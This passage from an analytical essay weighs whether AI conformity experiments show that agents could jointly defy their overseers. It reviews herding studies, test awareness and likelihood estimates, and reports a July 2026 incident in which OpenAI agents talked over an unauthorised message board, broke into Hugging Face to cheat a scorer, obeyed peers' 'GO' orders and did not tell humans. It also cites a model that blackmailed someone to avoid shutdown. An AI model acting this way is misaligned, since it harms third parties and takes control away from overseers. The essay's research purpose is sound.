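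"Misaligned" means only that a group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, so the term can apply to a choice between pizza and pasta. "Individually aligned" is also a narrow term. It is based on the bias h, which comes from agents' choices when they can see what the others support and doesn't measure whether an agent follows instructions or acts on human values. The experimenters also created the misaligned states themselves by choosing the starting opinions or adding stubborn agents.

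The experiment had no overseer, but one could apply its result to defection by letting A stand for following an overseer and B for defying it. The agents would then begin at the stable point where nearly all of them comply. With the invented figures, more than about 60 per cent would have to defect before the rest tended to follow, unless some of the defectors were stubborn.

Conformity would become dangerous if something else pushed many agents past the tipping point at once. In Christiano's crisis, a shock might make a large share of the systems fail for a common reason. Conformity could then lead the rest to follow and keep them from switching back after the shock had passed. A minority might also tip the group by looking larger than it is. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts much more than the others can have the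 effect of a majority.

### Agreement among identical copies

The agents in each population in these experiments were normally copies of one model, so they might agree because they share weights rather than because they influence each other. If 90 per cent of a model's copies would each keep working after an order to stop, a group of them would look coordinated even if they had exchanged no messages.

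*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, an October 2026 study by Farnoosh Hashemi and colleagues, can distinguish shared preferences from influence. For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds" with the same 48 newly written songs. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In one world, 1,440 agents acted without information about the others. In the other sixteen, each with 720 agents, every agent saw how many recommendations each song had already received. Eight of these also listed the most recommended songs first.

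The world without counts shows the effect of shared preferences alone. When the researchers split its agents into random halves, both halves recommended the songs in almost the same proportions. Different songs became popular in different worlds among the rest, whereas the same songs should have won every time if shared preferences explained the results. The model, songs and procedure were the same, so the difference must have come from how early recommendations affected later ones. Under both kinds of influence, all 13 models showed more variation between worlds than between the two halves of the world without counts.

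To study defection with the same design, researchers would run many separate groups from the same starting point, as well as testing what happens when the channels between agents are cut. If some groups defected almost entirely and others hardly at all, but only when agents could see their peers, peer influence would be the better explanation.

Early choices in the song study had lasting effects. For all 13 models, when the counts also determined the order of the list, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. The study compares its results with an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, whereas the models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because people listened to the music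 and could try as many songs as they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to pick four.

In the song experiment, models that scored higher on a general test of capability departed less from their independent choices. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found the opposite, that more capable models followed the majority more closely. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. An agent choosing between k and z can base its choice only on what the others chose, whereas an agent given lyrics can judge the song. An overseer's order would also give an agent something besides its peers to consider, so the song task is the better comparison for defection. If this explanation is right, more capable models might be less influenced by their peers, at least while the merits of the choice are clear to them.

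Identical copies also change how a cascade unfolds. Granovetter's riot spreads because people have different thresholds, so each person who joins brings the count up to the next person's threshold. If a hundred copies all had a threshold of 50, they would ignore 49 defectors, but the rest would all switch once there were 50. A few initiators would be less likely to set off such a group than a varied one, but there would be less warning before it switched. Groups that mix models could behave quite differently, since the thresholds of Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini were so far apart.

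### What agents see and what a choice costs

The group experiments differ in what they show their agents, but none attaches a serious cost to a choice.

| Study | What an agent chooses | What it sees of the others | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia | one of two letters | every agent's current choice | nothing |
| Ashery and colleagues | a letter | its partners in the last few meetings | 50 points |
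| De Marzo and colleagues | one of two opinions | every agent's current choice | nothing |
| Hashemi and colleagues | songs to recommend | total recommendations | nothing |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | yes or no | the share of its contacts that disagree | nothing |

The prompt forces the agents to look at this information just before they choose. Deployed agents might see only a few of their peers' actions, and agents that defied their overseers would have good reason to hide it. The x in the formula would then be the share of agents that an agent can see defecting, which might stay near zero while the true share grew. Secrecy would slow a cascade that depended on imitation, but it would also deprive overseers of a warning.

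What an agent stands to lose by switching affects the curve. If a group of agents had a high cut-off in the payoff model, f would stay close to zero over most of its range, and the tipping point, if there were one, would be much higher than for a choice between two letters. The tipping points in these experiments therefore don't carry over to defection, even for the same models.

Ashery's game is the closest of these experiments to strategic coordination, because agents earned points for matching their partners, so following others served their own goals. But both partners gained from every match and no overseer stood to lose from it, so the agents never had to decide whether joining was worth the risk.

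Premise 3 therefore correctly describes how steep response curves add up. The experiments show that language models can have such curves when the choice is free, but none measured a curve for disobeying an overseer. The closest evidence outside the experiments is the record of how OpenAI's agents joined one another in July 2026, when no experimenter controlled what each agent saw.

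## Applying the results to future systems in a crisis

Premise 4 is that results from the tested models, which were answering prompts, also apply to later autonomous systems in a crisis. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for researchers who run experiments in politics and development, describes external validity in terms of persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. If AI models take the place of persons, the conformity experiments differ from coordinated defection in all four.

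| | In the experiments | In the feared event |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | a few existing models, each run many times | later systems, perhaps trained differently |
| Treatments | lines that the experimenter wrote | the messages and actions of real agents, which have records and private channels |
| Outcomes | a changed answer | an action that may be irreversible |
| Settings | a short exchange with almost nothing at stake | a rare and costly emergency, perhaps at a moment the agents choose |

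A difference between the experiments and a future crisis matters only if it changes how peers influence agents. It might change only the size of the effect, so that agents would still tend to follow their peers, though more or less often than in the experiments. Even the direction is uncertain, however, because some of the tested models moved away from their peers' answers.

### Many runs of a few models

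Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's 197,976 trials came from only six models, made by three companies. A hundred replies from one model to the same question show how much that model's answers vary, but not how the next model will answer. The researchers partly allowed for this by calculating their margins of error from at most 60 pairs, each consisting of one model and one sentence, instead of from single trials.

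Repeated runs are more informative about copies of the tested model. If a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that disobeys a certain order in 1 per cent of runs, about 100 will disobey it. But deployed copies would have their own instructions, files and memories, whereas every trial in this experiment was a new chat containing a single message.

Applying the results to the next generation of models is harder. Munger (2019) argues in *Knowledge Decays* that social science findings lose their value when the things under study change quickly, which he treats as a matter of external validity. Language models change faster than most things social scientists study. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It also reports that the new model is slightly more susceptible to harmful system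 prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. One update therefore moved two traits related to deference in opposite directions. Model size isn't a better guide, since larger models were more independent in BenchForm but not in the speaker-free tests.

Repeating the experiments also can't reveal a disposition that none of the tested models has. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes behave well until defection benefits them. If only later models have both the goals and the foresight to behave this way, today's samples don't include the kind of system he fears.

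### Peers with records and private channels

Unlike scripted peers, real agents leave records and can plan together. Before joining a peer, an agent might check whether that peer had told the truth in the past and done what it claimed. Two agents with a private channel could agree on a time to act and revise their plan if something went wrong.

Scripted peers may have less influence than real ones, because a line such as "Participant 3 chose C" carries no risk for its supposed speaker. Open disobedience does carry risk, which makes it a more credible signal, like the violence of Bueno de Mesquita's vanguard. On the other hand, a real overseer can counter that influence by sending messages, correcting false claims and disconnecting agents, and the usual conformity prompt includes no overseer.

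Seemingly minor details of a treatment can also determine whether it has an effect. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023) describes a study by Song and Schwarz in which people judged invented food additives more harmful if their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka later found the same effect with the original ten names, but it disappeared when they used a standard procedure to generate 50 new ones. Experimenters write conformity prompts by hand too, so a finding needs to hold in new scenarios as well as in new runs of the same scenario.

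### From an answer to an action

When a model changes its answer from B to C, there are no consequences to reverse. Social psychologists face a similar gap between what they can easily measure and what they care about. According to *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur*, Campbell and Brauer searched the research on reducing prejudice for randomised experiments that measured consequential outcomes, such as grades or staff turnover, at least a month after the intervention. They found very few, and even those usually showed an effect on only one of many measures.

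Defection would normally take many steps, which could make it either less or more likely than a test with one answer suggests. Suppose an agent has started to follow its peers but has a 10 per cent chance of reconsidering at each of 20 steps. It will complete all of them only about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰). But if one irreversible step is enough, and the agent has 100 opportunities to take it with a 1 per cent probability each time, it will take the step at least once about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). These figures are invented and assume independent chances, but they show why nobody can convert a conformity rate into a rate of harmful action without knowing how the action unfolds.

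Training could make a model easier to sway on a trivia question than on whether to join in sabotage. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and they probably put much less effort into training them to stand by their answers to trivia questions.

### A crisis, perhaps at a chosen moment

All the conformity experiments took place in calm conditions, so no statistical adjustment to their data can show what a crisis would change. Researchers have to reason from mechanisms instead.

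Tests run in calm conditions could understate or overstate the danger in a crisis. Models in the picture tasks conformed more when the colours were hard to tell apart, and in an emergency it may be hard to tell which orders are genuine or which action is safe. The agent's expected loss, L, might also be lower if overseers are busy. But the danger could be smaller if operators disconnect agents early, or if an agent with conflicting information stops and asks for help.

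Writing "the power grid has failed" in a prompt doesn't weaken any real overseer or make joint action more likely to succeed.

Timing is a further problem because strategic agents, unlike earthquakes, would act when their chances of success were good. Suppose such an agent would join a defection in only one situation in 10,000. An evaluator who tested it in 1,000 randomly selected situations would have about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it join. The evaluator could improve the odds by looking for the situations that most favour defection, but those are the hardest to stage convincingly.

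### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook answered the common complaint that psychology experiments are artificial by arguing that experimenters often don't intend to generalise to the real world. They may want to test what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or to find out whether something can occur at all, even if it rarely does. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* gives Asch's experiment as a good example. People seldom judge the length of lines in a group, but Asch wanted to know whether mild social pressure could change what they said, and it could.

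Mook's defence explains why the conformity experiments can be useful even though they are artificial. For example, one careful experiment can refute a developer's claim that a model which knows the right answer will keep to it whatever other agents write. The developer would then need another safeguard if it had relied on that claim.

But the defence covers only what occurred in the experiments, which made models switch answers, votes and opinions. They did not make a group of agents defy an overseer, so they don't show that coordinated defection can occur, let alone that it will. Premise 4 is a prediction, a kind of claim that Mook said many experiments were never meant to support.

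Mook also argued that artificial conditions can sometimes strengthen a generalisation. If an effect appears under conditions that ought to prevent it, it should be at least as strong under more favourable ones. Conformity in Asch's experiments was surprising because the lines were so easy to compare. The artificial conditions in the AI conformity experiments mostly make following easier than it would be in coordinated defection, because the model loses nothing by following, receives no contrary order and has to produce only a letter or a word. An agent that joined its peers against a clear order, when it had much to lose, would provide stronger evidence.

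The 2023 article accepts Mook's distinction but argues that social psychologists have stopped too early. It compares their field with drug development, where researchers screen thousands of new molecules each year and more than 99 per cent prove useless in more complex tests. Mitchell (2012) similarly warns that a laboratory may create some of the phenomena studied there. Conformity research is at a comparable stage, with many demonstrations and few tests under realistic conditions, although the failure rate for molecules is not evidence about AI.

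### The comparison with ape language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make a related criticism of research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers took this as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was a repeated request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

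Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in work on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few hypotheses and control conditions, weak theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In one study, for example, researchers instructed models to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The models did so, and the researchers presented this as a warning that models might deliberately underperform in tests, but they did not rule out that the models were simply following instructions.

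Conformity research largely avoids the first fault because it reports rates over many trials. It also compares answers given with and without peers, though most studies lack a speaker-free control. The third and fourth faults are more serious when the results are applied to defection. Researchers have no agreed theory of which results would distinguish an agent that defers from one that coordinates, and a term such as "misaligned" can make a group's choice between two opinions sound like a revolt.

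Summerfield and colleagues suggest a useful check that keeps the conflict in an experiment but replaces the menacing story with a harmless one. Suppose a company tells an agent to recommend ice cream, and five other agents recommend cake. If the agent deviates from this instruction as often as it deviates from an order to stop work when five others carry on, its deviation from the stop order probably shows how the model handles conflicting text and is weak evidence that it is willing to defy people. If it deviates from the stop order much less often, that would suggest it treats such an order differently.

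They also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls for more evidence of propensity. Conformity experiments measure a propensity, because their prompts usually don't tell the model to agree with the others. But it is a propensity to adopt an answer, and evidence of it isn't evidence of a propensity to defect just because both involve following peers.

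Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports some of the replies to the paper's criticisms from researchers who run scheming evaluations. Sören Mindermann said the criticisms apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests, and the paper itself says they don't apply to every study. Ryan Greenblatt felt that the paper grouped his work with weaker studies, although it said his experiment on models that avoid retraining had a strong control condition.

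Aengus Lynch defended a study in which a model threatened to reveal a man's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. His team had deliberately closed off milder options, for instance by adding that the chief executive was on a plane. Lynch said the study was meant to show people what the risks look like, and that the model could still have accepted its replacement. His defence is close to Mook's and has the same limit. The study shows that a model can resort to blackmail in such a scene, but it gives little idea of how often one would do so elsewhere.

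Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose conduct on stage does not predict their behavior elsewhere. The comparison is helpful for tests such as the fruit vote, where the prompt assigned the model a preference. It is less reassuring about deployed agents, because companies assign them roles too, and people would suffer the consequences of what the agents did in those roles. Whether the experimental results apply to deployed agents depends on whether the role in the experiment is similar enough to the role at work.

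### Recognising a test

Suppose a model is a strategic agent and recognises that it is in an experiment. In the payoff model, it joins a defection when p > L / (G + L). Joining five fictional agents can't weaken a real overseer, so G, the gain from success, is zero. The cut-off is then 1, so the agent won't join however confident it is about its peers, and it can look compliant without trying to deceive anyone. If it also expects its developers to retrain it after a bad result, it has a reason to hide its disposition, which is Christiano's point about seeming nice.

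A question about line lengths wouldn't expose such an agent either. The agent has nothing to gain from answering correctly or incorrectly, so it may well follow or ignore the group for the same reasons as any other model.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. It cites evidence that leading models can tell test transcripts from those of ordinary use substantially better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation. An image classifier can sort indoor from outdoor photographs without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors.

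Researchers often estimate a model's awareness of being tested by looking for comments such as "this appears to be a test" in its written reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), six open models each produced 3,000 replies to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. Between 93.9 and 99.8 per cent of the replies showed no sign of awareness, depending on the model, and no more than 0.2 per cent mentioned a test explicitly or adapted to it.

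Such low rates can be misleading, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's published report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an attempt to detect this from the model's activations. The analysis found signs of awareness in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The results for single turns within the transcripts are below.

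| Awareness of being tested | Share of turns (%) |
|---|---|
| none detected | 83.0 |
| unclear signs in the activations | 9.4 |
| in the activations only | 6.5 |
| in the written output only | 0.8 |
| in both | 0.3 |

The activations showed clear signs of test awareness in 6.8 per cent of turns, but the written output mentioned a test in fewer than one in twenty of those. If the researchers interpreted the activations correctly, someone reading only the output would have missed nearly all of these cases.

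Awareness of being tested does not follow a simple trend across later models. Anthropic found significantly more written awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It describes the rates in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and says the awareness was not always verbalised. According to the LessWrong post *claude opus 4 8 the system card*, Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, but data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. The post adds that Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

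Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is also disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which the effect on open models' answers was small at most. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful system prompts, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. That could mean the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. But noticing that a request looks contrived might also be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would notice this outside tests too.

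None of these figures comes from a conformity experiment. Agents may well realize they are being tested more often in those experiments, because a multiple-choice question that six strangers answer identically looks more like a test than most office work does. How much this would change the conformity rate is unknown.

### How far a result should move belief

Likelihood ratios show how much a result should count, given these doubts. An example calculation starts with a prior, or initial probability, of 10 per cent that a given system is disposed to coordinated defection. All the numbers in it are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real values.

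Suppose that 80 per cent of disposed systems conform in an Asch-type test, and that 75 per cent of other systems do too. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are disposed and 80 of those conform. Of the other 900, 675 conform. A system that conforms is therefore one of 755, of which 80 are disposed:

80 ÷ (80 + 675) ≈ 10.6 per cent.

If the system does not conform, it belongs to a group of 20 disposed systems and 225 others, so the probability that it is disposed falls to 20 ÷ 245, or about 8.2 per cent. Either result is weak evidence because disposed systems and the others behave so similarly.

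Now suppose that a better test leads 60 per cent of disposed systems to join a defection, but only 10 per cent of the others. Then 60 disposed systems and 90 others join, so the probability that a system is disposed rises to 40 per cent if it joins. If it doesn't join, the probability falls to 4.7 per cent. Fewer disposed systems join in this test than conform in the Asch-type test, but joining is much stronger evidence because few other systems do it. The likelihood ratio is 6, compared with 1.07 for conformity.

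More conformity studies would not make up for the low likelihood ratio. Even ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.07, would together raise a probability of 10 per cent only to about 17 per cent. In practice the findings would not be independent, and the later ones would add very little, because a model that follows repeated text will probably do so in all ten studies, whether or not it is disposed to defect.

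Evaluation awareness would weaken even the better test. If half of the disposed systems that would have joined recognised the test and declined to join, 30 of them would still join along with the 90 others, and the probability would rise only to 25 per cent. If five in six recognised it and declined, only 10 would join, the ratio would be 1 and the result would provide no evidence either way.

Applying the results to the next generation of models weakens the evidence again. Suppose the better test gives a probability of 40 per cent for the tested model, and there is an even chance that its successor shares its disposition. If it doesn't, the result is irrelevant and the successor's probability stays at 10 per cent. The successor's overall probability is therefore the average of 40 and 10, or 25 per cent. The same calculation for the conformity finding gives 10.3 per cent.

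### Who would dispute the numbers

People disagree about the prior. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, an online essay, puts the probability of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold at about 15 per cent, down from the 25 per cent its author might have guessed in 2022. A schemer could act alone, so scheming is not the same as coordinated defection, but a reader who finds these figures plausible might start with a prior well above 1 per cent, while one who thinks training rarely produces hidden goals might start below that. The table applies the two tests to three priors.

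| Prior (%) | Conforms | Does not conform | Joins in the better test | Does not join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10.6 | 8.2 | 40.0 | 4.7 |
| 25 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 66.7 | 12.9 |

The conformity result changes each of the three readers' views only slightly. The better test would change their views a good deal, but they would still disagree.

One could argue for a higher or a lower ratio for conformity. Someone who thinks that most participants in a harmful joint action would be deferring followers could expect 90 per cent of disposed systems to conform and only 60 per cent of others, which would raise the 10 per cent prior to 14.3 per cent. Someone who thinks that strategic systems would be harder to lead than ordinary ones might expect 60 per cent of disposed systems to conform and 75 per cent of others. Conformity would then be slight evidence against the hypothesis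 and would lower the probability to 8.2 per cent. *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, another online essay, similarly questions whether the observations people cite as evidence of hidden goals in general are much more probable if systems have such goals than if they don't.

Critics of staged scenarios would mainly dispute the better test's figure of 10 per cent for systems that are not disposed to defect. If 40 per cent of those systems joined because they were playing along with a dramatic story, the probability after a positive result would be 14.3 per cent instead of 40. People worried about evaluation awareness would instead question the figure of 60 per cent for systems that are disposed to defect, and a system's refusal to join would do little to reassure them. *Scheming in the wild* argues for collecting evidence from real incidents, which would avoid scenes designed to provoke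 misbehaviour. But real incidents have no control group, so investigators have to reconstruct from logs what each agent saw and why it acted.

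## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents acted together

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face together while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nobody had told them to do it, and no experimenter had written the messages they received from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of the agents' reasons. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

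### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, and its instructions rule out any other method. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into this way, which is a flaw in the test.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such tests from 7 July. It meant to keep them apart, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a system they all used. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded that its task was impossible asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

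Most of the agents were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to deceive the scorer, many of them assigned by a single coordinating agent. Some hoped that Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data, held records showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so submitting the flag would have been enough and the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

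### From 20 to 90 per cent

Early on 11 July, one agent found a working way into Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20 per cent were taking part before this demonstration, and over 90 per cent eventually did. The number taking part therefore rose from about 107 to at least 480, which means that roughly seven in eight of the agents not yet involved joined.

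The increase in participation looks like the abrupt switch that premise 3 describes, but it can't be used to estimate a threshold, because the agents learned at almost the same time that the attack worked and that more of their peers were joining it. An agent that cared only whether the method was useful would also have joined at that point, however many others had. If hundreds of such agents read the same post, participation would rise as steeply as in a cascade, even though none of them had a threshold.

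The 90 per cent figure also covers only agents that had already found the board and stayed for hours, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. About 58 per cent of all 1,200 agents that used the board joined the attack, though some of the others may have stopped running before it began. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, so neither figure applies to them.

### The reasons agents wrote down

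These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Wijk and colleagues took the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label the reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| a solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
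| logins or systems that the agents could share | 66 |
| general exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| a way to restart the software under test | 25 |
| helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

For about 60 of the agents, the main reason appeared to be to understand the scorer, and for about 30, to find solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

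Most agents expected the attack to help them cheat, although many had no clear idea how. They often acted on a broad hope of finding something interesting to share. Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help peers, which was more obvious in the agents' other work on the board. There, agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they did not seem to leave the effort to others.

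Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One noted this, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It gave two reasons for continuing, that the task was impossible and that its peers were already doing it, and nobody can tell whether either would have been enough alone. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only between three and six in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of those agents did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to report, but they did not look for one.

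The agents wrote these chains of thought before acting, which makes them better evidence than the explanations BenchForm's models gave after changing their answers. Still, a chain of thought can omit whatever influenced the model most.

### Sacrifice and refusal

Some experiments on the test required an agent to end its own run or break its own copy of the software, which would almost certainly make the agent fail. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably ones with little of their computing budget left. Many volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early.

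One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another told it that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the first agent mentioned a gut feeling against throwing away its remaining budget but gave more weight to "continuity and fairness". It seems to have decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues are not sure that it did. A different agent, with a very large budget left, also hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

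Not every agent went along. The one that had first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it at the end of its own task, but cancelled because it judged that the others would learn too little to justify the risk to its score.

The investigators also report that one agent refused to join the attack. In their paraphrase, it reasoned that another agent's uploads were malicious activity that it should avoid. A different agent kept using stolen logins but would not shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The vetoing agent used the same name as the one that had found the logins for the attack. Peers could therefore restrain an agent as well as encourage it, but the investigators found that ethical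 concerns rarely changed what agents did.

### How far to trust the account

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their report does not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

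OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. One of these concerns how the main model was trained, which matters for judging how much of its behaviour came from training. OpenAI also let them quote only 30 excerpts of reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased the rest.

The investigators could not run the main model, so they could not change one condition and see whether agents would still join. Because the transcripts were long, they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

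Critics have objected that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation can redact the report and decide whether to invite the investigators again. They also called the team too small and the questions too narrow, and argued that relying on a model involved in the incident would fail badly if models really were colluding. Wijk and colleagues concede that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their claims. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use.

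In OpenAI's favour, it invited them back twice and gave them much fuller data. The transcripts from the second visit covered about 30 per cent of the agents' activity, and the final set covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The size of the board is therefore fairly well established. The number of attackers and their reasons are less certain, because both depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels.

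### Deference to other agents

OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. On the last, it found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. In its example, an agent paused because it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. On another occasion, a leading agent asked the rest to hold, and one of them reasoned that it should wait for permission.

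In this incident, agents took direction from their peers about actions with serious consequences, which the conformity experiments had not tested. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training to collaborate in certain cases could explain why they treated each other's messages as instructions.

But deference explains only part of the attack. An assignment or division of labour was a reason for only 25 of the 100 agents in the table, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as "a sprawling hierarchy". Agents also ignored requests to pause and interfered with each other's work. Gizmodo interpreted the incident as groupthink and peer pressure. The sacrifices are good evidence of pressure, but most agents that joined the attack had reasons connected with their own tasks.

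Much of what the agents took from the board was also true and easy to check. An agent that tries a login and finds it works is not conforming in Asch's sense, because the evidence supports the group. The mistaken belief about the scorer is a more likely case of informational conformity. Some agents had drawn it from the published paper themselves, but others could have picked it up from warnings on the board.

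### Copies with the same problem

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a single internal research model and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all of them had started on the same test. Many might therefore have behaved alike without influencing one another.

An earlier case in OpenAI's technical report supports this. During training on 13 May, an agent could not find a file it needed, so it used a login that someone had exposed online to look for the file on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not mention any help from other agents. This was far less serious than the July attack, but it shows an agent responding to a blocked task in a similar way two months earlier.

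Agents also came up with the same ideas separately. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox on the board for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent introduced mailboxes, apparently without knowing about the first. The founder of the main board also didn't know that other agents had started using a different board about five hours earlier.

Training may have given the agents a shared readiness to cooperate. OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents on some tasks, and it believes they generalised from this to unauthorised communication. Such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, which also trained while agents had an unintended message board. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared system in early July, it erased the old messages, but agents were communicating again by 8 July. They could not have got the idea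 from the erased messages, so it probably came from their training or their situation.

A shared cause cannot explain everything the agents did, though. Hundreds of agents used logins that one of them had found and posted, and some volunteered to give up their own runs for peers they knew only through the board. Shared weights might explain why so many agents responded to the posts in the same way, but the posts still changed what the agents did. Being copies may even have made coordination easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone, perhaps because the agents shared a model and had similar tasks.

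### Strategic coordination

Some of the agents' behaviour does fit the definition of strategic coordination. They divided up the work, planned around what others were doing and looked for a way to cheat that would help them all. The coordinating agent reasoned: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." A few agents traded favours.

The transcripts described by Wijk and colleagues do not show agents estimating how many others would defy their overseers before deciding whether to do so themselves. The agents wrote a great deal about losing their score but rarely about people catching them. In the payoff model, an agent that expects to lose nothing by joining (L = 0) has a cut-off of zero, so it will join even if it expects little support. An agent acting alone could also hope to learn something from Hugging Face. The incident therefore barely tested whether agents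 wait to defect until they think enough others will join to make it safe, the behavior that makes coordinated defection hard to predict.

The sacrifices are a better test, because the agents had something to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose, volunteers considered their remaining chances, and one agent withdrew because the risk was too great. These agents were sensitive to L, as strategic agents would be. But the benefit went to others, often after the volunteer's run had ended. An agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by volunteering, even if it thought that score was already lost. Volunteering makes strategic sense only if the agent had come to treat the group's success as its own goal. If it had adopted that goal from its peers, as OpenAI's finding suggests, then it deferred to them about what to pursue and reasoned strategically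 about how to pursue it. Premise 2 treats deference and strategic reasoning as alternatives, but the agents in this incident may have combined them.

### No crisis and no sign of a long-hidden preference

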